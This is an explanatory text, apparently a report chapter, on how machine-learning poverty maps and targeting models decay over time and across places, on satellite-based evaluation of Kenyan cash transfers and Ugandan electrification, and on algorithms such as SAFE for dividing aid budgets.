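Poverty models lose accuracy as their training data age. In Togo, using data up to two years old would have erased most of the phone model's advantage over targeting whole prefectures. Proxy means tests lose roughly 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points of accuracy a year. A sudden crisis can immediately make any of these models badly wrong, and funding cuts since early 2025 have reduced the number of surveys that could reveal the errors.

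### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it later runs on. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) divides it into data drift, in which the inputs change, and concept drift, in which the link between the inputs and welfare changes.

Suppose 20% of a region's phone users own a smartphone. Owners average 70 points on an asset index and other users average 40, so the regional average is 46. Data drift occurs if incomes rise and smartphone ownership grows to 40%, while both groups' averages stay the same. The model's regional estimate then correctly rises to 52.

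Concept drift occurs if smartphones instead become cheap and 60% of people own one without anyone being richer. The model still gives every owner 70 points, so its estimate rises to 58 although the true average is still 46.

An analyst can detect data drift by comparing new inputs with old ones. But in both cases here the analyst would see only that more people have smartphones. Finding out whether they are also richer takes a new survey. (People may also change how they use their phones because a payment depends on it, as they did in a Kenyan experiment.)

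### Phone records in Togo and Haiti

Aiken and colleagues tested how old data affects the phone model behind Togo's Novissi program. They tried to find the poorest 29% of 7,064 people from the 2020 phone survey whose numbers had also been active in 2019. They compared a model with current data to one trained on the 2018–2019 household survey, and ran the second model on both current and old phone records.

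With the old data, the share of people whom the model classified correctly fell by 3 to 4 percentage points, a relative drop of 4% to 6%. Precision, the share of payments that would go to the poorest 29%, fell by 5 to 7 points, a relative drop of 10% to 14%. Part of the decline came from using an old model, and part came from using old phone records.

Aiken and colleagues describe these losses as nearly as large as the phone model's gain over choosing by area, but that depends on how the areas are chosen. In the main rural test, the phone model's precision was 8 points higher than choosing whole prefectures and 14 points higher than choosing cantons by satellite map. Old data would cancel most of the gain over prefectures but at most half of the gain over the map.

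The test may overstate the effect of age, because the older survey was national and in person while the newer one was rural and by phone. But it also left out the 21% of people in the 2020 survey whose phone numbers were not on the network in 2019. A program relying on the old records would have had no score for them.

In Haiti, Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues followed 505 phone users. Interviewers recorded their assets in person in 2018 and by phone in April 2021. The country's largest operator supplied call records from soon after the first survey and just before the second. A model trained on the 2018 data explained 19% of the variation in wealth in 2018 but only 13% in 2021.

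In the paper's results table, the model trained on the new data explained 10% of the variation in wealth and the old model explained 13%, so retraining would not have helped in this sample. According to the abstract, the old model did 15% to 30% worse than one trained on the new data, but that range roughly matches the old model's decline from its own 2018 performance. With so few people, the difference between 10% and 13% could be chance, but phone records seem to have become less informative about wealth.

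One likely reason is WhatsApp, because when people call and text through an app, the operator's log records how much data they used but not whom they contacted or how often. Spending patterns of poorer and richer people also became more alike. Between the two periods, the average top-up rose by 27% among people who were in the poorest third in 2018 and by 4% among those who were in the richest.

Households also moved within the wealth ranking. Only 41% of households in the poorest fifth in 2018 were still there in 2021, so even a perfect record of wealth in 2018 would have been a bad guide to who was poor in 2021. Some of this movement is probably measurement error, since the index used only 14 yes-or-no questions about assets. The pandemic may also have forced some families to sell possessions. The sample is biased towards stability, because wealthier people were more likely to keep their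 phone numbers and stay in the study.

### Old formulas and old household records

The formula of a proxy means test can go out of date, and so can the household records that officials feed into it. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) measured both effects with ten years of national surveys from four African countries. With current data, the tests had inclusion and exclusion errors of 42.4% on average. Each year without an update added 1.7 percentage points to these errors.

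Programs typically update their data every five to eight years. If errors kept growing at the same rate, they would rise from the original 42.4% to about 51% after five years and 56% after eight. The paper describes this as a 19% to 32% decline in accuracy, which appears to be the increase relative to the original error. A later version of *Moving targets*, with six countries, estimates that accuracy falls by 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

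Outdated household records reduced accuracy about three times as much as an outdated formula did. A family may have lost its cattle or had two more children since an official last visited, but the formula still uses the old answers. Fitting a new formula to a new survey would therefore recover only about a quarter of the lost accuracy, and recovering the rest would require visiting the households again. After weighing the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected payments, the researchers recommend that most programs do both every one to three years.

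Satellites and phone networks have the advantage of supplying new data constantly at little cost. If the same proportions held for them, new data would prevent most of the decay, and only the model would need updating. Nobody has tested whether the proportions hold.

Zheng and colleagues found that wealth figures from Malawi's 2008 census explained only 42% of the variation in wealth there in 2018. They trained a satellite model, Tempov, on old data and ran it on images from up to ten years later. It kept much of its accuracy when the old data came from a full census, while some competing models failed badly. Where accuracy had fallen, adding 5% of the newer census restored it. In another test in Malawi, Tempov needed data from only 144 surveyed places to be about as accurate as competing models were with the whole survey. A satellite model therefore still needs new survey data to stay current,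 but a small survey may be enough.

### Why housing and assets miss a crisis

A crisis can make a model's estimates unreliable within weeks. The World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis* (2026) examines this problem in survey-to-survey imputation, a method for estimating poverty in the years between full consumption surveys. Analysts use the last full survey to estimate how consumption depends on household traits. They then collect data on 10 to 20 of those traits in a short new survey and use them to predict consumption.

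Most of the traits that poverty models use, such as housing, assets, schooling and household size, change slowly. Suppose a perfect model predicts f(x), the average welfare of households with traits x. If a crisis then lowers everyone's welfare by s but leaves x unchanged, the model still predicts f(x), so its estimates are too high by s on average. A better algorithm would not correct this error, because it would only bring predictions closer to the outdated f(x).

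The World Bank's economists compared linear regression with three machine learning methods, including deep learning, on pairs of surveys from three countries:

- In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the first COVID-19 lockdowns. Without fast-changing variables, the models predicted a fall. With them, linear regression gave 21.2%.
- In Afghanistan, poverty rose from 38.3% to 54.5% between 2011/12 and 2016/17. The models predicted 34% to 43% without fast-changing variables, and linear regression gave 53.3% with them.
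- In Rwanda, where the economy was growing, all four methods did well without the extra variables because housing and assets improved along with consumption.

The effect can be much larger than in these countries. In one simulation, the model estimated a poverty rate of 46% when the true rate was 84%. Adding one fast-changing variable removed almost all of the error.

The helpful variables include whether a household ate meat or sugar in the past week, whether it has enough food, how it rates its own economic situation, and whether its members currently have work. They help only if their relation to welfare stays the same. A food that people buy more of when they become poorer can make the model's estimates wrong. Employment can too, if people keep their jobs while prices rise faster than their wages.

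Satellite images show none of these variables. In J-PAL's four-country comparison, phone records also predicted asset wealth better than they predicted food security. A program for people hit by a sudden crisis therefore has to ask them at least a few questions.

### Models that win in one year and fail in the next

An agency that tries several models has to choose one before it knows the true poverty rate. The World Bank's *Best within years, wrong across years* describes a contest that recreated this choice, which the Bank ran with DrivenData, a company that runs data science competitions. Entrants trained models on three surveys that included consumption, then predicted poverty in three newer surveys with the consumption data removed. During the contest they could see their scores on data from 2015 to 2018, but the final ranking depended on their scores on data from 2022, which they could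 not see.

Each entrant could submit many models but had to pick one for the final ranking. Nearly half did not pick their best one. Of the entrants whose best model would have put them in the top ten, only one finished there. Models that scored well on the earlier data generally had good final results, but small leads often disappeared or reversed.

This is another case of selecting partly on error, because the highest score is partly due to chance. The economy had also changed, so some models may have scored well because of relationships that no longer held. Many models implied that poverty had fallen when it had risen. Entrants did not know which country the data came from, so they could not use news of a recession to reject an implausible result. A government could use such news, and the World Bank's team recommends checking estimates against economic growth and the labour market before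 publishing them.

### Training in some countries and predicting in others

A distribution shift can also occur when a model is applied in a country it wasn't trained on. *High-Resolution Poverty Maps in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2020) trained a model on 24 African countries and tested it on a 25th, repeating this for each country. In South Africa, the model trained on other countries explained 60% of the variation in wealth, compared with 73% for a model trained on South African data. In Ethiopia the loss was much smaller, from 94% to 92%. In Burkina Faso, Kenya, Sierra Leone and Togo, the model trained on other countries did better than one trained on the country's own data, perhaps because it had so much more training data.

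Moving a model from a general population to refugees was much harder. *Transfer Learning for Socioeconomic Estimation in Forced-Displacement Settings* (Ndung'u, Daoud and colleagues, 2026) tested a satellite model from Pettersson's group, trained on DHS surveys of about 1.2 million households in 36 African countries. The model had explained 72% of the variation in wealth in countries left out of its training. The researchers, led by the UN refugee agency UNHCR, applied it unchanged to areas of South Sudan, Cameroon and Zambia where refugees and other displaced people live. There, its estimates clustered near the average of its training data, and its R² was close to zero or negative.

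They then retrained part of the model on UNHCR's own surveys, which covered only 608 map squares in the three countries. R² on squares in new areas rose to 0.62 in South Sudan, 0.44 in Zambia and 0.28 in Cameroon. The original model had failed partly because UNHCR's index, unlike the one it was trained to predict, also covers food and, in some surveys, land. The retrained model also had new data on buildings, so retraining may not explain all of the improvement. Still, a model that scored well in ordinary countries failed completely in refugee areas, and only local surveys revealed the failure.

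### The supply of surveys since 2025

In early 2025, the US government cancelled its contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which was worth $236.8 million and would have run until 2029 (Jerving 2026, *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut*). Abdel Ghany counts about 60 affected surveys, including some already in progress in 25 countries. For several months, new users could not access even the old data (King, *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*).

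In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave $39 million to keep the DHS Program's archive open and finish some of its surveys, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. Abdel Ghany reports that this money supports fieldwork in fewer than 15 priority countries. By May 2026, the program had released six new datasets in six months and had 15 surveys under way, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026). The program still maintains its archive and its repository of geographic data, so researchers can build maps much as before. But it has paused revising its questionnaire, and some countries have delayed their surveys. A UN task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027.

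Other surveys are also at risk. For *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), the same task force sent questions to statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 65 that gave relevant answers, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 in low-income countries. The cuts affected 181 surveys of all kinds, of which about one in six was cancelled and three in ten were delayed. These figures are rough because half of the offices did not reply. Some offices are considering using alternative data sources more widely, but satellite and phone estimates depend on the same surveys that are losing funding.

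The DHS used to survey a country roughly every five years, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. If a country misses one round, its newest training data may be ten years old by the next survey. The survey data behind Pettersson and colleagues' 2026 map of Africa end in about 2020. Even a fully funded DHS would miss many sudden crises, because it does not measure consumption.

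Checking a map takes much less data than building one. Pettersson and colleagues' intervals imply a typical error of about 9 points for a single neighbourhood. If those errors were independent, a survey of 100 randomly chosen neighbourhoods could estimate the average error to within 2 points, which is enough to show that a map had become 3 points too optimistic. Errors tend to be similar in nearby places, so the survey would need somewhat more than 100. Without a new survey, the map's estimates and intervals would look as precise as before.

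Ndung'u and colleagues ran their retrained model on images of South Sudan from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and its average welfare estimate for the areas they studied fell by 27% over the two years. The war in neighbouring Sudan makes a real decline plausible, but the model was trained on surveys done in 2023 and 2024, and no one has surveyed the same places since. The researchers call the result an unvalidated projection and recommend using it to decide where to send field teams first.

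## Kenya: measuring the effect of cash transfers from space

Satellite images can also help judge whether a program worked. In rural Kenya, researchers used building size to estimate how much a cash program had raised recipients' wealth. Their estimate was close to that of a field survey. An estimate based on roof material was about twice the survey's, and night lights showed no effect.

### The trial and the images

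GiveDirectly, the charity that later funded part of Togo's program, ran a randomized trial in 653 Kenyan villages between 2014 and 2017. In 328 of them, it gave $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof, about a third of the population. This was about 75% of what such a household spends in a year. Households with thatched roofs in the other 325 villages received nothing and served as the control group. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) found large gains in recipients' consumption and assets.

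*Using Satellite Imagery and Deep Learning to Evaluate the Impact* (Huang, Hsiang and Gonzalez-Navarro, 2021) tested whether images taken after the program would show the same thing. A local census had recorded where all 65,385 households in the area lived and which of them were due to receive money. The researchers divided the area into squares about 100 metres wide, most with no more than five households. They compared squares containing recipients with squares containing eligible households from the control group.

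A neural network outlined every building in Google's daytime images, at about 30 centimetres per pixel. The researchers sorted the roofs by colour into thatch, tin and paint, and took night-light data from a separate satellite product. As a check, they simulated 100 random allocations of the transfers, and the estimated effects of these centred on zero.

### From buildings to wealth

The researchers converted the program's effect on building area into a change in wealth, because building area is not itself a measure of welfare. They used an Engel curve, which describes how spending on a good changes as households get richer. Using surveyed households from the control group, they fitted a straight line for building area as a function of wealth. Dividing the program's effect on building area by the slope of that line gives the change in wealth that would normally accompany an effect of that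 size. The published figures imply a slope of about 1.9 square metres per $100 of wealth.

The table shows the effect of one transfer, worth $1,871. That amount and the wealth figures are in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices.

| Measure | Effect (95% interval) | Implied gain in wealth (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Building area | 7.9 m² (2.3 to 13.5) | $425 ($61 to $788) |
| Tin-roofed area | 13.6 m² (9.6 to 17.6) | about twice the survey's figure |
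| Night lights | none detected | slightly negative, very imprecise |
| Field survey | | $556 ($485 to $626) |

A donor who judged the program by night lights alone would have seen no benefit, although recipients were clearly better off. Building area gave a useful estimate, but its interval is five times as wide as the survey's. In a trial a quarter of this size, the interval would have been about twice as wide and would have included zero.

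Huang and colleagues estimate that their method costs $0.006 per household, compared with $18 to $300 for a survey. That figure almost certainly leaves out the census that located the recipients and the survey behind the Engel curve. The researchers point out that the curve could come from an existing consumption survey, because the survey doesn't need to include anyone from the program. They also found similar curves for eligible and ineligible households with the same wealth.

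Egger and colleagues found large benefits for households that received no transfer, partly because recipients spent their money locally. If some of those benefits reached the control group, both the satellite and survey comparisons understate the program's effect.

### Why the roofs exaggerated the gain

The conversion assumes that the program changes housing only by making people richer. Let b be the slope of the Engel curve, Δw the true gain in wealth, and d any change in housing that the program causes directly. The measured change in housing is b × Δw + d. Dividing by b gives an estimated gain of Δw + d/b, which is correct only if d is zero.

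For tin roofs, d was probably large. Only households with thatched roofs could get the money, and Huang and colleagues argue that this prompted recipients to buy better roofs to show that they had used the money well. A lump sum also makes a large purchase easier than the same amount earned gradually. Since the roof-based estimate was about twice the survey estimate, only about half of the extra tin roofing seems to reflect greater wealth.

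*Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) proposes a test for this problem. If a program affects the images only through welfare, different features of the images should give the same estimate of its effect. In Kenya, the estimates from building area and tin roofs differed by a factor of more than two, which would have warned an evaluator who had no field survey. However, the test can't show which estimate is wrong, and two estimates can match even when both are wrong.

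Huang and colleagues could drop roof material because they had measured it separately. An evaluator who uses a neural network to predict wealth directly from pixels cannot easily exclude roofs, because the network may combine them with other features in the image.

### Food or roofs: two invented projects

Suppose that, among households in a district without any aid, those with $100 more in yearly consumption have 2 square metres more metal roofing on average. A donor therefore counts each additional square metre as a gain of $50. A manager can choose between two projects that cost $400 per household:

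- The first gives each family $400 worth of food. Its consumption rises by $400, including a little money it no longer needs for food and spends on 2 square metres of roofing.
- The second replaces 20 square metres of thatch with metal. The family stays drier and no longer has to repair the thatch, which is worth $150 to it.

| Project | Cost | True gain | New metal roofing | Satellite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
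| Food | $400 | $400 | 2 m² | $100 |
| Roofs | $400 | $150 | 20 m² | $1,000 |

A manager paid according to the satellite score will choose the roofs, which score ten times as high but do less than half as much good. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, not fraud, since the roofs are real. Metal roofs are common among richer families mainly because those families can afford them, and giving a poor family the same roof doesn't raise its income to match theirs.

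A randomized trial would not reveal the mistake, because it would correctly find that the second project produces ten times as much new roofing. The error would occur later, when the roofing is converted to dollars. A survey that used an asset index might also miss it, because such indexes usually count building materials.

If the donor ignored roofs and based the payment on building area, a manager who knew this could increase the area by giving every family a shed. Measuring building area worked for Huang and colleagues in Kenya, where nobody had designed the program to raise a satellite score.

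### How predicted wealth hides part of a real effect

Evaluators often skip the Engel curve and compare a model's predicted wealth in places with and without the program. Rambachan and colleagues surveyed leading general-interest economics journals from 2015 to 2024 and found this method in half of the papers that used remotely sensed outcomes. It tends to understate real effects because predictions shrink toward the mean.

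Pettersson and colleagues show why in their 2025 paper on reusing one map for many trials. Suppose that a place's predicted wealth equals k times its true wealth, plus a constant m and a random error unrelated to the program. If true wealth averages T in treated places and C in control places, the predictions average kT + m and kC + m. The difference is k(T − C), so the evaluator finds only k times the true effect. With the average k of 0.79 in their African data, a real gain of 5 points would look like a gain of about 4. A larger trial would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

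An Engel curve avoids this because it describes housing as a function of wealth, and the researchers then read it backwards. If they had instead predicted wealth from housing and applied that line to the change in housing, their estimate would have been smaller by a factor equal to R². (The Engel curve has its own weakness. Random errors in the surveyed wealth figures flatten the line, which makes the estimated gain too large.)

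The difference matters most when the images contain little information. A model that learns nothing from them predicts average wealth everywhere, so the evaluator finds an effect of zero with a very narrow interval. Huang and colleagues' conversion of night lights instead gave an interval too wide to be mistaken for evidence that the transfers had no effect.

Rambachan and colleagues point out that shrinkage can reverse the sign of an average effect if the amount of shrinkage differs between groups. Suppose half of a program's villages gain 4 points and half lose 2, for an average gain of 1. If the model captures 20% of the gains but 80% of the losses, it will show changes of +0.8 and −1.6, for an average loss of 0.4.

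### Correcting the map once for all trials

The corrections for shrinkage in wealth maps also work for program effects. An evaluator can divide the measured effect by k, or apply Tweedie's correction separately to treated and control places. Neither correction requires a new survey, so one team could publish a map with its correction and others could use them to evaluate many programs.

Pettersson and colleagues tested these methods in a simulation with known effects. The table shows how much the estimated effect rose for each one-unit rise in the true effect, so an unbiased method would score 1.

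| Method | Score | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.54 | nothing further |
| Penalty for bias during training | 0.64 | a retrained model |
| Dividing by k | 1.01 | held-out surveys from the map's making |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | held-out surveys from the map's making |
| Adding true measurements | 0.99 | a new survey of 10% of the sample |

The improvement was smaller with real data. The researchers compared African districts with and without World Bank or Chinese aid projects, first using surveyed wealth and then using predicted wealth. Uncorrected predictions missed the surveyed difference by an average of 0.69 points on a 100-point index, and Tweedie's correction reduced this error to 0.57. The test shows how well predictions reproduce a survey's comparison, but not whether that comparison gives the projects' true effects, because donors don't choose project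 sites at random.

These corrections also assume that a program changes the images the way ordinary differences in wealth do. The food project would raise predicted wealth by much less than k times its true effect, and the roof project probably by much more, so no single k would be right for both. Pettersson and colleagues warn against treating corrected predictions as fully unbiased.

### Adding a small sample of true measurements

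A more reliable remedy is to survey some of the households in the program and measure the satellite's error there. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, does this as follows:

1. Calculate the satellite estimate of the effect for all households.
2. Survey a random sample of treated and control households, and calculate the effect there from both the satellite data and the survey.
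3. Subtract the difference between those two results from the first estimate.

In the hypothetical roof project, the satellite estimate for everyone is a gain of $1,000. Suppose the satellite data show a gain of $980 in the surveyed sample, but the interviews show a gain of only $130. Subtracting the $850 difference from $1,000 leaves a corrected estimate of $150. If the donor picks the sample at random after the work is finished and pays according to the corrected estimate, the manager no longer has a reason to prefer roofs.

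The surveys have sampling error too. In the aid comparison, adding true measurements for 10% of the sample gave an average error of 0.73 points, slightly worse than no correction, although large enough samples did better than Tweedie's correction. The surveyed households also have to be representative of the households being studied. Rambachan and colleagues show that the method can be badly biased if the true measurements come from another region or period, where poverty or the program's effect may differ.

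Their own method can use survey data from elsewhere. It assumes that poor villages look the same in satellite images in both places, even if the number of poor villages differs. Suppose an image score averages 0.60 in poor villages and 0.40 in others, a gap of 0.20. If the average score in a trial is 0.02 lower in treated villages than in control villages, the program has reduced the share of poor villages by 0.02/0.20, or 10 percentage points. An evaluator who treated the score as a predicted poverty rate would report a reduction of only 2 points.

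Rambachan and colleagues tried this on a randomized trial of biometric payment cards in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. They used poverty data from only 136 of the trial's 291 sub-districts, along with satellite data and records from villages outside the trial. Their estimates for three measures of poverty were close to those based on poverty data from all 291 sub-districts. Prediction-powered inference was impossible because none of the 136 sub-districts had received the cards early.

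The method still requires that the program affect the images only through welfare, unless the outside data include places with and without the same treatment. A check of this assumption in India gave a borderline result for consumption, and the roof project would violate the assumption completely.

### Uganda: when the program is visible in the evidence

Electrification poses the same problem as the roof project. A model that associates night lights with wealth will rate a village as richer as soon as it gets electric lights, even if residents have gained nothing else.

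*Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, Ratledge and colleagues' study of Uganda's power grid, used only daytime Landsat images and excluded nighttime lights. The images are too coarse to show power lines clearly. The researchers also removed the question about electricity from the asset index that the model learned to predict. These steps stop the model from directly detecting an electricity connection, but it could still mistake other changes near a new line, such as a few shops, for a rise in household wealth.

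The surveys had not covered the same villages each time, so the researchers used the model to estimate each village's wealth every year from 2006 to 2016. They compared villages within 2 kilometres of power lines built in 2011 or 2012 with villages that still had no grid in 2016. Connected villages might have gained wealth faster even without the grid, so the researchers used earlier trends and the unconnected villages to estimate how wealth would have changed in that case.

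In the earlier version of the paper, access to the grid raised village wealth by an estimated 0.22 points on the index (95% interval 0.08 to 0.37), or 0.17 standard deviations of wealth in Uganda. The later version in *Nature*, *Using machine learning to assess the livelihood impact of electricity access*, gives an effect of up to 0.15 standard deviations.

The result depended on how the researchers trained the model. The main estimate came from a model trained with their penalty against shrinkage. A model with standard training predicted wealth more accurately overall but estimated an effect of only 0.13 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.24. An evaluator who chose the more accurate model could have concluded there was no clear evidence of a benefit.

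Unlike in Kenya, there was no field survey of the same villages to check the size of the effect. A simple comparison using only the existing surveys gave a similar estimate, but its interval included zero. Experiments in Kenya had found little benefit from connecting individual households to electricity. Ratledge and colleagues suggest that electricity may help more when it reaches a whole community, for example by creating local jobs.

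## Algorithms that divide an aid budget

In Nigeria, Togo and Bangladesh, models ranked places or people, and officials decided how much to pay and how far down the list to go. An algorithm can make those decisions too, by searching for the division of a budget that best meets a stated goal. Researchers have tested one such algorithm on household surveys and another in simulations. Both achieved more with a given budget than simpler rules did, but neither has distributed real aid. Both also choose among people or places based on their current conditions. An algorithm that instead chose projects by their effect on a predicted score could make much worse mistakes.

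### Choosing payments that leave the least poverty

The formula of a proxy means test minimizes prediction error, which is not the same as minimizing poverty. Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, looked directly for the payments that would leave the least poverty within a budget:

minimize E[L(Y + t(X))] over all payment rules t, subject to E[t(X)] ≤ B and t(X) ≥ 0

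- X is the list of traits that an official can observe, such as household size, roof and schooling.
- Y is the household's consumption per person before any payment. The survey measured it, but a program would not know it.
- t(X) is the payment per person to a household with those traits.
- L is the loss, a number for how bad it is to end up consuming Y + t(X).
- E is the average over the population, and B is the budget per person.

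The choice of L determines who gets the money. The algorithm minimizes the poverty rate if L counts the people below the poverty line, and the poverty gap if L is the amount by which a person falls short of the line.

Suppose an agency can give 10 cents a day to everyone in one of two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 60 people are below the poverty line, but only 5 are within 10 cents of it. In the second, 20 are below the line and 15 are within 10 cents. Paying the second group lifts 15 people over the line instead of 5, so an algorithm that minimizes the poverty rate chooses the better-off group. But the payment reduces the total shortfall by about $5.75 a day in the first group and only $1.25 in the second. Sahoo and colleagues therefore minimize the poverty gap.

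If everyone with the same traits gets one more cent, the group's average shortfall falls by one cent times the share of its members who are still poor. Money should therefore go first to the group with the highest share still poor, until that share matches another group's. When the budget runs out, every group that has received money has the same share still poor.

Suppose this common rate is 5% and the poverty line is $2.15 a day. If 5% of the people in large families with thatched roofs live on less than $0.90, everyone in such families gets the difference, $1.25 a day. To estimate levels like $0.90, the researchers trained neural networks with the same kind of uneven penalty that produced the intervals on the 2026 map of Africa.

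When an agency gives aid to a group but can't tell which members are the poorest, most members get more than they need. A proxy means test uses only the group's average, so a group whose average is above the cut-off gets nothing, even if many of its members are poor.

### The cost in 23 countries

Sahoo and colleagues applied the method to surveys from 23 countries that together have half of the world's extremely poor people. They used a poverty line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices, which the World Bank has since replaced with the $3 line. They trained the algorithm to set payments using 60% of each survey, then measured the remaining poverty in the other 40%.

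Cutting the poverty rate from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. The table compares this with other policies. The last three amounts follow from the paper's percentages.

| Policy | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of everyone's consumption, for the same fall in the poverty gap | $31 billion |
| Payments that vary with traits | $170 billion |
| One payment size per country, with size and eligibility chosen to minimize the gap | $243 billion |
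| Proxy means test paying $2.15 a day | about $290 billion |
| The same payment to everyone in a country | about $330 billion |
| $2.15 a day to everyone | about $900 billion |

The $170 billion is 5.5 times the fall in the poverty gap, so most of the money is needed because the policy can't identify exactly who is poor. It is 19% of the cost of a universal income of $2.15 a day. That comparison overstates the advantage of targeting, because the universal income would end extreme poverty completely, whereas the targeted policy would leave 1% in poverty. A smaller universal payment, set in each country to leave 1% in poverty, would cost about twice as much as the targeted policy.

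How much targeting saves depends heavily on how many people are poor. In Malawi, where 70% of people were below the poverty line, a universal payment would cost little more than the best targeted one. Targeting saves much more in countries such as Colombia, where few people are poor. It also saves less as the goal gets stricter, because reaching the last few poor people means paying almost everyone.

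Minimizing the poverty rate directly did not reduce it at a lower cost than minimizing the poverty gap. Minimizing the rate requires estimating how many people in each group are just below the poverty line, which is harder to learn from a survey than the levels used to minimize the gap.

### What the cost estimate assumes

The algorithm used traits recorded in surveys. Sahoo and colleagues plan to test satellite images and phone records later. They chose traits that officials could plausibly verify and left out ethnicity, religion and caste. Someone would still have to visit every household to record the chosen traits.

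The calculation treats a dollar paid as a dollar consumed. It assumes that recipients keep their other income, that nobody changes their traits to get a larger payment, and that the money arrives in full. It also uses traits and consumption recorded at the same time. A real program would use older data, and proxy means tests in Africa became less accurate with each year their data aged.

Administration would add to the cost, but probably not much. Sahoo and colleagues cite registration costs of $1 to $3 per household and payment fees of about 1% to 3%. Effects on the wider economy could be larger. The policy would cost 11% of GDP in the average country in the sample, and foreign money on that scale could push up the exchange rate. On the other hand, the Kenyan cash trial found that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by about $2.50, an effect the calculation leaves out.

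The researchers estimate that reaching 1% worldwide would cost $318 billion a year, or 0.3% of global GDP. Rich countries' foreign aid came to 0.21% of global GDP in 2023.

### SAFE: pay, refuse or survey

Pettersson and colleagues start with their satellite estimates of neighbourhood wealth so that they don't have to visit everyone. Their algorithm, SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control), acts on an estimate if it is clear enough and otherwise sends a survey team.

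#### Conformal calibration

To judge whether an estimate is clear enough, the algorithm needs intervals with a known error rate. Conformal calibration provides them by using surveyed places that the model has never seen. With 99 such places, it works as follows:

1. For each place, calculate how far the true score lies outside the model's interval. If it lies inside, the distance to the nearer end counts as a negative number.
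2. Sort the 99 numbers from smallest to largest.
3. Widen every new interval at both ends by the 90th number. (If that number is negative, the intervals shrink.)

If a new place comes from the same population, its number is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th. In that case, the adjusted interval contains the true score. This holds even for a bad model, though its intervals will be very wide.

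#### Abstaining near the line

A program with a poverty line only needs to determine whether a place is above or below it. Pettersson and colleagues therefore calibrate the two ends of the interval separately. They use calibration places below the line to set the lower end, so that the rule misclassifies at most 5% of poor places as non-poor. They use calibration places above the line to set the upper end, so that it misclassifies at most 5% of non-poor places as poor. If the interval contains the line, the rule leaves the place unclassified.

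With the line at 20 points on their wealth index, the results were:

| Rule | Poor places wrongly cleared | Other places wrongly flagged | Places classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 20% | 13% | 100% |
| Ordinary 95% conformal intervals | 1% | 0% | 34% |
| Separate calibration of each end | 5% | 5% | 69% |

Ordinary intervals are wider than they need to be here because they also allow for errors that would not move a place across the line. In the earlier example of 1,000 neighbourhoods, 350 of them poor, point estimates missed about 70 poor neighbourhoods and wrongly flagged about 86 others. The new rule would miss about 18 and wrongly flag about 33, but leave about 307 undecided.

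#### Dividing the budget

SAFE pays the places below the line, refuses those above it and surveys the undecided ones. An official sets the largest acceptable share of poor places to leave out. The algorithm then tries different settings for how readily to pay without a survey, and keeps the one with the highest value of

(T − c × N_survey) / N_aid

where T is the total budget, c is the cost of surveying one place, N_survey is the number of places surveyed and N_aid is the number paid.

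Suppose the budget is $100,000 for 1,000 neighbourhoods and each survey costs $100. Surveying 300 neighbourhoods and paying 260 leaves $269 for each one paid. Surveying 100 and paying 300 leaves $300 for each, so the algorithm would choose the second plan even though it pays more neighbourhoods that are not poor.

Pettersson and colleagues simulated SAFE in 17 African countries, using models trained only on other countries. The poorest quarter of neighbourhoods in each country were eligible. They varied the permitted exclusion rate from 0 to 30%, and throughout that range SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient on average than paying everywhere, surveying everywhere or using ordinary intervals.

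The size of SAFE's advantage depends on the budget, which the researchers set at exactly the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would leave nothing to give away. With ten times the budget, a full survey would use only a tenth of the money, and SAFE could save little. Some real programs may be closer to this second case. The Bangladeshi program had $50 per household, or $15,000 for a neighbourhood of 300 households, while a national survey of 1,000 clusters costs roughly $1,500 to $2,000 per cluster.

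#### When the guarantee fails

The error limits hold only if the calibration places resemble the places the program serves. They may not hold if the sample comes from before a war or from another region. Pettersson and colleagues recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where a program operates, repeated as conditions change.

The limits are also averages. A rule that misses 5% of all poor neighbourhoods could miss 2% of poor villages and 20% of poor city districts. It misses places that look prosperous in satellite images, so the same ones would probably be missed every year. Because SAFE treats eligibility as yes or no, missing a destitute place counts the same as missing one just below the line.

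### Do the poorest gain the most?

Both algorithms direct money to people or places that have little. If some households can do more with the same payment, an agency has to weigh need against benefit. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, measured this conflict in the Kenyan trial of $1,000 cash transfers. (Paul Niehaus, who also worked on the 23-country study, co-founded GiveDirectly, which made the payments.)

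The researchers had data on 4,749 eligible households, including 16 traits recorded before the transfers. They used these traits to predict how much each household would consume per person without the money and how much its total consumption would rise with it. They then compared the half of households predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most, two groups that could overlap.

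The transfer raised consumption 64% more in the half that gained most than in the most deprived half. But without the transfer, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the half that gained most. Household size was by far the best predictor of both gains and deprivation. Larger households gained more and were better off to begin with, perhaps because they had more working-age adults. Since every household got the same sum, a larger household's gain had to support more people.

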